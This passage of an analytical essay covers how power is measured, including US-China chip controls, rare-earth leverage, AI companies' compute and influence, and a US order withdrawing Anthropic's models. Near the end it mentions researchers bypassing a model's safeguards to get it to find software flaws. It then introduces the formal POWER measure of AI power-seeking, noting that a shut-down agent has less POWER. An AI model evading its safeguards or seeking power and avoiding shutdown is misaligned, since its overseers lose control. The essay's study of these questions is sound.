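The US State Department partly fills this gap by reporting to Congress on the votes for which it lobbied extensively. Suppose that after a country receives aid, its agreement with the United States rises from 40% to 60% on these votes and from 35% to 40% on all others. The smaller rise is perhaps due to a new government. Subtracting it from the larger one leaves 15 points, or 0.15 on Dahl's scale, as an estimate of the combined influence of aid and lobbying. This estimate is good only if the new government's views would have affected both kinds of vote equally.

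Ten of the UN Security Council's 15 seats rotate among countries that serve two-year terms. Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker (2006) found that American aid to a country rises by 59% on average while it has a seat. Aid falls again after the term ends, so a lasting friendship with the United States is an unlikely explanation. But the study is better evidence that the US government thought votes were worth paying for than that the payments changed any votes.

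Even a well-measured compliance rate is hard to interpret without a comparison. Baldwin cites an estimate that economic sanctions succeed 35% of the time, which many scholars consider poor, and points out that a baseball player who hit at that rate would be doing very well. A government choosing between sanctions, aid and diplomacy needs to know the success rate and cost of each for the same goal.

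Voting records also don't show influence on a resolution's wording, which diplomats may soften to win the support of a powerful state's friends. The Jerusalem resolution of December 2017 expressed regret at "recent decisions" and did not name the United States. An analyst would need the earlier drafts, and probably the diplomats' letters, to find out whether American pressure contributed to this wording.

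## Chips and rare earths in the contest between the United States and China

Several organizations now rank countries by their AI resources, and they put the United States far ahead of China. The simplest rankings count compute, the computing capacity (mostly AI chips) that developers need to train and run AI models. The American research group Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself.

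Chips vary in speed, so Epoch AI counts them in *H100-equivalents*, named after Nvidia's H100 chip. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, Google's TPUv7 chip can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Adding up chips this way makes more sense than averaging soldiers and steel, because the chips do much the same job. But peak speed doesn't reflect differences in memory and software, and Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and full of bugs.

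Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Tool is closer to CINC. It combines 42 indicators, including journal articles, private investment and AI laws, using weights chosen by a panel of experts (Campus Technology's *United States Leads in Stanford HAI Global AI Ranking*, 2024). In the 2025 edition, the United States scored 78.60, China 36.95 and India 21.59 (Aigazine's *US Tops 2025 AI Rankings with 78.60 Score as 36 Countries Compete*). As with CINC, a high score on one indicator can make up for a low score on another, so a country without chips can recover some points by publishing papers or passing laws. The tool also doesn't specify an opponent or purpose, although Stanford announced the 2024 edition under the title *Global AI Power Rankings*.

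Whether the United States leads China, and by how much, depends on the indicator. China is ahead on CINC, but the United States has about 2.1 times China's vibrancy score, seven times its compute and, according to The Next Web (2026), 23 times its private AI investment.

The same chip can also count for different countries. If an American company owns a data centre in Malaysia and rents it to a Chinese developer, the chips are Malaysian by location, American by ownership and Chinese by use. *AI Chip Owners* counts chips by ownership and leaves out smuggled ones. Use is harder to track. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses compute without better information, and calls for a scheme such as "Know Your Customer", which requires sellers to check their customers' identities.

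None of these leads in resources was matched by an equally large lead in models. In March 2026 the best American model had 1,503 points on Arena, a leaderboard on which people choose between two models' answers, and the best Chinese model had 1,464. The Next Web describes this as a lead of under three percent, but a percentage means little here because the scale has no natural zero. Arena scores work like chess ratings. With a lead of 39 points, the probability that a user prefers the American model's answer is

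1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56

### The chip controls

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in advanced chips. Three weeks later the Commerce Department restricted exports of these chips to China, citing China's military modernization as a main reason. President Donald Trump has also used chips to bargain. The controls therefore have at least three aims: slowing Chinese AI development, limiting military use and winning concessions.

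| Date | Change in US policy |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Companies need licences to sell China the fastest AI chips and many chipmaking machines |
| October 2023 | Tighter limits cover chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just below the first ones |
| December 2024 | New controls on chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need |
| April–August 2025 | The government stops sales of Nvidia's weaker H20 chip, then allows them for 15% of the revenue |
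| January 2026 | Officials consider sales of the more powerful H200 case by case |
| November 2026 | Companies in five other countries need licences to receive advanced chips |

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security revised the original rule in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). In 2024, the bureau said it wanted to "impair the capability" of certain countries to make advanced chips. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that the bureau would refuse to license chips like the H200. Trump had announced the change in December 2025, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

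The newest US rule requires licences for chip shipments to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil. It targets a loophole that let Chinese companies rent abroad the advanced Nvidia chips they cannot legally buy, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026). China called the rule economic coercion and promised to respond, according to Xinhua's *US chip export restrictions 'typical economic coercion'* (2026).

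### Whether the controls slowed Chinese models

The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. The Next Web reports that R1 briefly matched the best American model in February. DeepSeek said the final training run for V3, the model underlying R1, used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips and cost about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research.

Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with the October 2022 rule and could sell it legally until the revision a year later. DeepSeek's R1 is therefore good evidence that the first limits were badly drawn. Many people concluded that the controls had failed, but R1 is weak evidence about the stricter limits. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

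Chips from before October 2023 explain less of what Chinese developers have done since. Moonshot, another Chinese company, released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. According to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), by early December it was the strongest *open-weight* model (one that anyone can download and run). The best Chinese open-weight models are now some months behind the best American models, a real but small gap after four years of controls.

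One reason is that many chips still reached China. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025. Its median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's compute. Trade records also suggest smuggling. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rented abroad.

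Export controls can hold back a lot of compute even when some chips get past them. If 660,000 H100-equivalents is a third of China's total, China had about two million at the end of 2025. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* considers a US sale of three million H200s to China in 2026. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so the sale would raise China's stock from about two million H100-equivalents to five million. China could not produce that much compute itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

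Chinese models trail American ones by less than China's shortage of compute would suggest. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the growth of the world's AI compute at 3.3 times a year. If China's compute grew at that rate, it would take log(7.2) / log(3.3), or about 1.65 years (20 months), to reach the present American level, which is 7.2 times as high. Chinese models are less than 20 months behind, so their developers must be making up for part of the shortage in other ways. They can concentrate their chips on a few models and copy published methods. They can also train on the answers of American models, as OpenAI accused DeepSeek of doing. A developer that learns from the leader this way may follow closely but be unable to overtake it.

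Supporters of the controls reply that their main effect is still to come. This could become the kind of excuse Baldwin disliked, since a supporter can always say that the effect will arrive next year. But Epoch AI's forecasts make the argument testable. They show Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, producing less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory, that figure could fall to around 1% by 2028, because Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory that year and to get 9 times as much compute from each gigabyte, which would put Huawei's output at about 1/99 of Nvidia's. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, its output would still be only 11/99 of Nvidia's, or about 11%. If Chinese models are still just a few months behind at the end of 2028, even though smuggling and renting have shrunk, the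 argument for a delayed effect will be hard to defend.

The claim that controls raise costs already has better support. Epoch AI found that Chinese developers would rather train on Western chips but can use domestic ones at a higher cost. DeepSeek optimized its V4 model, released in April 2026, for Huawei's chips, and Reuters reported that DeepSeek had used them for some of the training. Cunningham points out in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that "training" could refer to the expensive first stage or to the much cheaper work that follows, and that Huawei did not specify which.

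Export controls on chips have probably limited how much AI China can run more than they have limited the quality of its best models, because a country can more easily afford one expensive training run than the chips needed to serve millions of users every day. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the largest American data centre. Releasing open weights eases this shortage, because foreign users can run the model on their own chips.

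### Military use and concessions

The Chinese army does not publish which chips it uses, so outsiders cannot measure how well export controls have limited military use. The controls may have little effect if the army needs only a small share of China's compute. For example, 20,000 H100-equivalents would be 1% of the total, and the government could supply the army first even if the controls halved that total. The army can also download the same open-weight models as everyone else. The controls are more likely to constrain it if it comes to need a large share of the country's compute, for instance to run huge numbers of AI agents.

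Using chips to win concessions works against the other two aims, because every H200 sold to China in a deal adds to its compute. This tactic also works only if China wants the chips. After Washington allowed H20 sales again in the summer of 2025, Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying them, partly to help domestic chipmakers. That autumn the United States won a concession from China only by giving up a new export control.

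### Dependence and cheap inputs

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that trade gives a country power because it can stop trading. The harder its partner would find it to do without the trade, the more power the country has. By 1938 Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's trade, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2% of Germany's. Ending that trade would have hurt Bulgaria badly, and most Germans would hardly have noticed. Baldwin, in *Interdependence and Power* (1980), defined dependence in the same way, as how much a party would lose by giving up a relationship.

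The price of an input is a poor guide to the cost of losing access to it. In a hypothetical example, a carmaker loses $8,000 for every car it cannot build, after savings on materials and wages.

| Input | Price per car | What the carmaker can do if the supplier stops | Cost of going without the supplier, per car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | $1,000 | Buy from another mill at a 10% higher price | $100 |
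| Rare-earth magnets | $100 | Nothing for six months | $8,000 |

The magnets cost a tenth as much as the steel but give their supplier 80 times as much leverage. A supplier also loses little revenue by withholding a cheap input. In 2024 the United States imported only about $170 million of rare-earth compounds and metals from all countries, according to the US Geological Survey. Nvidia's sales to China were about $17 billion in its financial year ending in January 2025. An embargo on chips therefore hurts American companies far more than an embargo on rare earths hurts Chinese companies.

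This leverage is easy to lose, however. A factory making 200,000 of these cars a year could stockpile six months' supply of magnets for $10 million and avoid a loss of $800 million. Given more time, a buyer can pay another supplier to produce the input. After China held back rare-earth shipments to Japan during a dispute in 2010, Japan invested in an Australian producer and reduced its reliance on China from about 90% to about 60%.

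The best-known precedent is the oil embargo of October 1973, when Arab exporters cut production and stopped selling oil to the United States and the Netherlands because of their support for Israel in its war with Egypt and Syria. The price of oil roughly quadrupled within months. CINC could not capture the weakness of depending on imported oil, because it counts energy consumption as a strength. The United States and Japan scored higher for burning the oil they imported.

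The exporters gained much less control than one might expect from the price rise. They wanted Israel to leave all the land it had occupied in 1967. Israel withdrew from the area near the Suez Canal in early 1974 but kept most of the territory, and most of the exporters ended the embargo in March. Japan, which imported nearly all its oil, did call on Israel to withdraw. The exporters also had trouble limiting the shortage to the countries they targeted, because oil companies spread it by sending those countries oil from elsewhere.

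### Rare earths and the truce

China can choose its targets more precisely. Rare earths are 17 metals, some of which go into the powerful magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. China refines more than 90% of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). In April 2025, two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began to require a licence for each export of seven of these metals. Officials could therefore delay one customer's shipment and approve another's. In May Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week because it ran short of magnets. In June the two governments agreed that China would speed up licences and the United States would lift some of its restrictions, including those on chip-design software.

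On 29 September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms already on its blacklists. Ten days later China announced controls on five more rare earths and on foreign products containing Chinese rare earths. Trump threatened an extra tariff of 100%. At a summit in South Korea on 30 October, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to a truce. China suspended its October controls for a year, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) did the same with the American ownership rule.

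If there was a 5% chance that Washington would have suspended its new rule that autumn without Chinese pressure, China's power over that decision was about 0.95 by Dahl's formula. By the same reasoning, the United States had considerable power over China's suspension. Each government had made the other suspend its latest measure, but China kept its April licences, which had already proved effective, and the United States kept its older chip controls.

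The truce was due to end on 10 November 2026. Before then, renewed controls could have halted production of goods from smartphones to F-35 fighter jets, according to Alternet's *Trump races to stop November 10 time bomb* (2026). Trump and Xi agreed to extend the truce when they met in Washington in September. On 9 November China confirmed that its October controls would remain suspended until 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). It later extended a similar suspension for gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 January, but kept its ban on exports for American military use, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

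The United States has received little of what it asked for since then. It wants China to buy more farm goods, ease its rare-earth controls and release two detained Americans. After the leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reported that China was on track to buy the soybeans it had promised, but only a fraction of the other farm goods. Rare-earth shipments were still far below earlier levels, and neither American was free. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the year's earlier summits had produced a framework for cutting tariffs on $30 billion of trade.

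China's leverage has limits too. It helped stop the ownership rule in 2025, but it did not keep new American chip restrictions from taking effect on the day the leaders met in Shenzhen. By early December China had not restored its suspended controls in response. One reason may be that every interruption encourages buyers to find other suppliers. In July 2025 the Pentagon bought a stake in MP Materials, the main American rare-earth producer, and guaranteed it a minimum price. In June 2026 China put export controls on MP Materials and nine other American companies in response to a Pentagon blacklist, according to *China moves against US rare earth, defence firms in 'calibrated' response* (Kok, 2026).

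Compute is the resource in which the United States is furthest ahead, but that lead depends on a foreign supplier, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to a disruption in semiconductor supplies. By that estimate, a disruption would harm China more, but it would also harm the United States.

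### Spreading a technology through the economy

Compute counts and leaderboards both favor the country that is first. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that how widely a country uses a new technology matters more in the long run. His theory concerns *general-purpose technologies* such as electricity and computers, which raise productivity only after many industries have learned to use them. This takes decades and requires many ordinary engineers as well as a few brilliant inventors.

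Ding's main evidence comes from three industrial revolutions. In the first, Britain had many mechanics who could put machines to work across its industries. In the second, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy because its manufacturers widely adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts. In the third, Japan led in consumer electronics and parts of the chip industry in the 1980s, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. Ding attributes Japan's failure to do so to the faster spread of computers through the American economy, helped by more training in software engineering.

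*The Diffusion Deficit in Scientific and Technological Power* (2023) argues that China is weaker than its best laboratories suggest. China ranked around 14th on average on international indicators of a country's ability to invent, but around 47th on indicators of its ability to spread inventions. A composite index that mixes the two kinds of indicator would hide this difference.

Three historical cases are few, and each has other possible explanations. For example, the United States had twice Britain's population by 1913, so it might have become the larger economy even with fewer machine tools. China is also good at spreading some technologies. It installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics, and cheap open-weight models may help its companies adopt AI. AI might also speed up AI research, in which case a short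 lead could grow before other countries caught up. Ding's history cannot rule this out, because electricity could not automate research into better generators.

Ding's theory also explains how countries become rich, and Mearsheimer would count that wealth as latent power. The theory does not explain the 2025 truce, in which China's leverage came from controlling the supply of a few metals.

If Ding is right, though, the chip controls could matter more than a comparison of the best models suggests. Running AI in every office and factory takes far more chips than the few large clusters needed to train a leading model. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. This may be a sign that AI is spreading more slowly through the Chinese economy. But Chinese companies also charge less and give many models away, so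 revenue could badly understate how much people use their models.

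## AI companies' spending and computing capacity compared with their influence

Amazon plans to spend more than any other company on data centres and other equipment in 2026, but it makes none of the leading AI models. Anthropic makes one but owns very few chips. A ranking of AI companies by money or compute therefore depends heavily on whether the analyst counts what a company buys, owns or uses.

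### Spending and model rankings

*Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) collects the companies' own figures for capital spending, which covers buildings, chips and other lasting equipment. The table's last column draws mainly on Epoch AI's account of how the owners use their chips.

| Company | Capital spending, 2026 | Main uses of its AI chips |
|---|---|---|
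| Amazon | $220 billion | Renting to Anthropic and other customers |
| Alphabet (Google) | up to $205 billion | Google DeepMind, search and advertising, renting |
| Microsoft | about $170 billion | Renting to OpenAI and other customers |
| Meta | up to $145 billion | Choosing posts and advertisements, its own AI models |
| SpaceX | up to $88 billion | Its laboratory SpaceXAI, renting to Anthropic and Google |

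Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, combines the results of many tests into an Intelligence Index. In November 2026 it ranked Google's new Gemini 4 Neon third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*). Alphabet, Google's parent company, is the only one of the four biggest spenders with its own model in the top three.

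Part of the mismatch between spending and influence comes from accounting. Amazon's capital spending includes warehouses, as well as data centres it builds for Anthropic to use for its models. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, less than a quarter of Amazon's capital spending, but most of OpenAI's commitment is rent. A company that buys $100 billion of equipment and uses it for five years pays $20 billion per year of use, ignoring interest and electricity. A tenant paying $50 billion could therefore get a year's use of equipment worth well over that amount.

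Companies also spend capital before the capacity it pays for is available. Meta's largest project, Hyperion, should reach its full size in 2028. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the capacity already running in early November, when New Carlisle had overtaken Colossus 2.

| Data centre | Power available to its computers | Owner or supplier | Laboratory |
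|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 MW | Amazon | Anthropic |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | 946 MW | SpaceX | SpaceXAI |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 MW | Oracle | OpenAI |

Each of these sites could draw more power than the city of San Diego uses on average. Epoch AI estimates the figures partly from satellite pictures of cooling equipment, and expects about 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The first two sites differ by only 10%, so their order is uncertain.

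### Owned, rented and used compute

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own more than 70% of the world's AI compute, and Google alone owns about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each laboratory uses, whoever owns it. The table compares these estimates with the laboratories' places on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index (2026) nine months later.

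| Laboratory | Compute used, December 2025 (million H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Place, early September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Joint 1st |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 7th |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Joint 1st |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 3rd |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4th |

Two Chinese laboratories, Moonshot and Z.AI, came fifth and sixth. Google ranked low only until it released its next models that autumn. Because a laboratory's rank on any day depends a good deal on who has released a model recently, a single leaderboard is a noisy test of what compute can do.

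Companies can also use the same amount of compute for different purposes. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used roughly half its compute in 2025, or about 870,000 H100-equivalents, for research and training, and the rest to answer users. Anthropic used two-thirds as much compute in total. It could have matched OpenAI's research and training compute by devoting 73% of its chips to that work, but whether it did is not publicly known.

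### From spending to models at Meta and Anthropic

Meta already owned a very large stock of chips when it released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, but the models disappointed many developers. Meta then paid about $14 billion for just under half of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new laboratory. In the third quarter of 2026, Meta's capital spending exceeded the cash its business generated.

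Much of that equipment serves Meta's advertising business, which earns nearly all of the company's revenue. Epoch AI doubts that the frontier laboratories at Google and Meta use even half of their parent companies' compute. Meta may be getting an excellent return on the rest, but a ranking of AI models would not measure that return.

In September Meta announced that its Muse Spark 1.3 model had caught up with its rivals (Wheatley, 2026, *Meta says it has caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI*). Artificial Analysis gave the model 48 points, a large improvement on 2025 but behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which each scored 53.

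Meta has since done better with cheap models. Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) reports that the small Muse Ember scores 36 at $0.14 per task, a third of what Anthropic charges for the same score. Meta's larger Muse Wonder scored 44 at $6.95 per task. These scores shouldn't be compared with September's, because Artificial Analysis keeps replacing the tests in its index.

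Anthropic reached the top by renting compute, mostly from Amazon and Google. It also uses Colossus 1, which belongs to SpaceX, so part of SpaceX's spending has gone into equipment that a competitor uses. Anthropic probably used about a fifth more compute than Meta's laboratory at the end of 2025, but the ranges overlap so much that Meta may have used more. The difference between their models must come largely from what studies of armies call conversion, or how effectively an organization turns resources into capability. For AI companies, this depends on things such as the quality of their researchers and data and the experiments they choose to run.

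Moonshot's performance is harder to reconcile with a ranking of laboratories by compute. Chinese developers are short of chips, yet Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 came within three points of Claude Fable 5 in July, at about a third of the cost per task.

Renting computing capacity makes a laboratory dependent on its suppliers. Google and SpaceX both compete with Anthropic, and either could decline to renew a contract. Hirschman's reasoning about trade implies that each supplier can demand less the more easily Anthropic can move its work to another.

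### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released its newest model in two versions. Mythos 5 went to a few trusted organizations that defend computer systems, and Fable 5, which has much stronger safeguards, went on general release. US officials tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to an Axios report cited in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

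On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using both models. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the government had given no details of its concern and was recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. The company still complied, and because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality, it shut off both models for everyone.

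Anthropic had the same amount of compute before and after the order. The government prevailed through legal authority, which is not included in any count of chips or money. Its power also depended on the means it used. If Anthropic had a 2% chance of withdrawing the models on its own, the government's power over that decision was, by Dahl's formula, 0.98 when it issued an order and roughly zero when it only asked.

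| Who | Domain (whom) | Scope (to do what) | Means | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government | Anthropic | Pause the release | Request | Failed |
| US government | Anthropic | Withdraw both models | Legal order | Anthropic complied at once |
| US government | Foreign users | Stop using the models | Order to Anthropic | They lost access until July |
| Anthropic | US government | Lift the order | Evidence, new safeguards, promises | Lifted after 18 days, for uncertain reasons |
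| US government | OpenAI | Limit the release of GPT-5.6 | Request, after the order to Anthropic | OpenAI complied |

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new filter that blocks the method more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models were available again the next day.

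Anthropic's efforts may have made little difference to the government's decision to lift the order. Soon after it was imposed, an official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps for a few weeks. Officials may therefore have always meant to lift it at about that time.

The government also obtained promises from Anthropic, which agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on procedures for future models and report malicious use, while the Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the settlement a "fragile truce". Anthropic also promised the government some of its compute for testing. These concessions somewhat overstate the government's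 influence, because Anthropic had been giving it early access to models for nearly two years and wanted a common standard for the industry.

It is less clear whether the government achieved its larger purpose. Anthropic found in tests that several other models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. If Anthropic is right, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to keep that ability from hackers, because the Commerce Department could not recall a Chinese model that people had already downloaded. The government had great control over Anthropic but much less over what attackers could do.

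The order's purpose is in doubt. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the government did not publish the order. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* points to a legal fight between Anthropic and the Defense Department that began in February. If officials wanted to punish the company, they would count the withdrawal as a success even if it made nobody safer.

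The order may have had its largest effect on OpenAI. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and it waited until July for approval to release it widely. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news", so OpenAI would probably have released the model widely in June if the government had not asked it to wait. The Center for American Progress argues that the treatment of Anthropic worked as an implicit threat. This is plausible because a similar request to Anthropic had failed only weeks earlier, though OpenAI may just have been more willing to cooperate.

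In October the government's rules were still secret. Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models the rules covered or whether companies could share models with foreign governments.

### Governments and customers that depend on the companies

Governments also depend on AI companies. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* observed that allied governments lost access to a model that was important to their security, and some European lawmakers complained of an American "kill switch". Anthropic had not wanted to cut off its foreign users, but Washington controlled whether it could serve them, so Washington held much of the leverage that their dependence created.

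The US government also needed Anthropic. On 26 June, the government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again, days before it lifted the controls on Fable 5. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, so losing access to it presumably hurt the people defending American networks. That need may have shortened the ban, but the evidence is circumstantial.

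Most customers can leave more easily. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol was within one point of Fable 5 on the Intelligence Index and cost much less per task. An office that uses Claude to summarize documents would lose little by switching, so Anthropic can't demand much from it, but a bank that has built its software around one model would find switching more expensive. The number of users is a poor measure of a company's influence without an estimate of how much those users would lose by switching.

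### Lobbying and campaign money

The companies did influence some rules, or at least got rules they liked. Trump's executive order of 2 June asked them to voluntarily give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release, down from up to 90 in an earlier draft. According to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, the administration was still reluctant to regulate the industry. Without records of what the companies asked for, nobody can tell how much they contributed to the shorter period. The change also helped them less than it seemed to, because ten days after the order the Commerce Department used a different law to get a model withdrawn.

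PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that the industry had "bet heavily" on Trump and that some in it now missed the previous administration's approach to regulation. Access to the president did not prevent this. Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, sat beside Trump at a G7 meeting on 17 June, and nine days later OpenAI was limiting its release. A seat beside the president is a means of influence, as an embassy is. Such access may matter more under what Axios' *AI+ Government* calls a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in particular companies, since officials not bound by published rules are freer to grant favours.

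The industry also tried to influence who would write the laws. Leading the Future, a campaign group whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. It opposed candidates who favoured strict state regulation of AI. Anthropic funded the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports such regulation.

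*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, judged that the industry's campaign groups did poorly in the November elections and that groups favouring safety rules did well. AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The article also argued that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though any bill would still need Trump's signature.

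Like Dahl's chameleon, a campaign group can build a record of wins by backing candidates who would have won anyway. Democrats won both houses by wide margins, so some groups may have done well or badly mainly because of the party they backed.

The group's spending may also have bought influence that election results don't capture, even where its candidates lost. For example, a legislator who fears a well-funded opponent might drop a bill before anyone notices. The results show only that a large campaign budget was not enough to win the races the industry cared about.

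### Compute as an early indicator

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for watching compute. It considers how governments could regulate AI, and compares compute with the other main inputs, data and algorithms. Anyone can copy an algorithm or a data set, but chips are physical objects that one can count and withhold. Only a few companies can make the best chips, and the large data centres that use them are hard to hide. A developer must also obtain many chips before it can train a leading model.

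Sara Hooker's *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) replied that the link between compute and what a model can do is uncertain and keeps changing. Small models had repeatedly outperformed much larger ones from a year or two before. This is a strong objection to treating a fixed number of calculations as a sign of danger, but a weaker one to comparing laboratories' compute in the same year, since they can all learn from recent research.

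Later usage figures give the indicator some support. The three laboratories that used the most compute in December 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimates, were also the three most used in November 2026. Three laboratories picked at random from the five would match one time in ten. Google was seventh on the leaderboard when Epoch AI published the estimates on 9 September, so a reader who trusted compute over the leaderboard would have correctly expected Google to rise. However, one success among five laboratories with overlapping ranges is weak evidence, and the estimates came out nine months after the date they describe.

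Such figures also go out of date quickly. OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold in two years, and Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A laboratory that added no chips for seven months would have a much smaller share of the total. Analysts should therefore compare laboratories' shares at the same date.

Compute helps predict who will be able to train and run leading models a year or so from now. It is a much better predictor of this than capital spending, provided the analyst counts the compute each laboratory uses. In June 2026, it would have helped little in predicting whether Anthropic could keep a model on the market against the government's wishes. The features that make compute easy to measure may even reduce its owners' independence, because a government that can find a company's data centres can also threaten to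 close them.

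## A formal measure of an AI agent's power

An AI agent is an AI model that acts on its own to pursue a goal, for example by sending emails, running programs or spending money. Anyone deciding which accounts and tools to give an agent would want to know how much power they confer. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) presents the best-known formal measure, which defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. The measure is called POWER, in capitals to distinguish it from the ordinary word.

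### How POWER works

The measure applies to a simplified world called a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in one of a finite number of *states*. The agent chooses an *action*, which determines the next state or the chances of each possible next state. A *reward function* gives every state a number for how well it serves a particular goal, and a *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. *Discounting* makes later rewards count for less. If the discount rate γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 if it arrives one step from now and 0.81 if it arrives two steps from now.

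For any goal R, some policy earns the highest total of discounted rewards that an agent starting in state s can expect. This total is the state's optimal value, V\*. POWER averages it over many possible goals:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over goals of [V\*(s) − R(s)]

The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the starting state, because the agent did not choose where it started. The fraction in front puts the result on the same scale as a single reward. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 10. Subtracting the first reward leaves 9, and multiplying by 0.1/0.9 gives 1.

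Suppose the goals are random, with each state's reward equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. An agent that is shut down stays in one state for good, and its POWER is 0.5, the average reward of a single state. An agent that can settle in either of two states will choose the better one, which raises its POWER to 2/3. If it can stay in only one of them and must return immediately after each visit to the other, its POWER is only 7/12 when γ is close to 1. POWER therefore depends on both how many options an agent has and how it can use them.

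### The theorem about keeping options open

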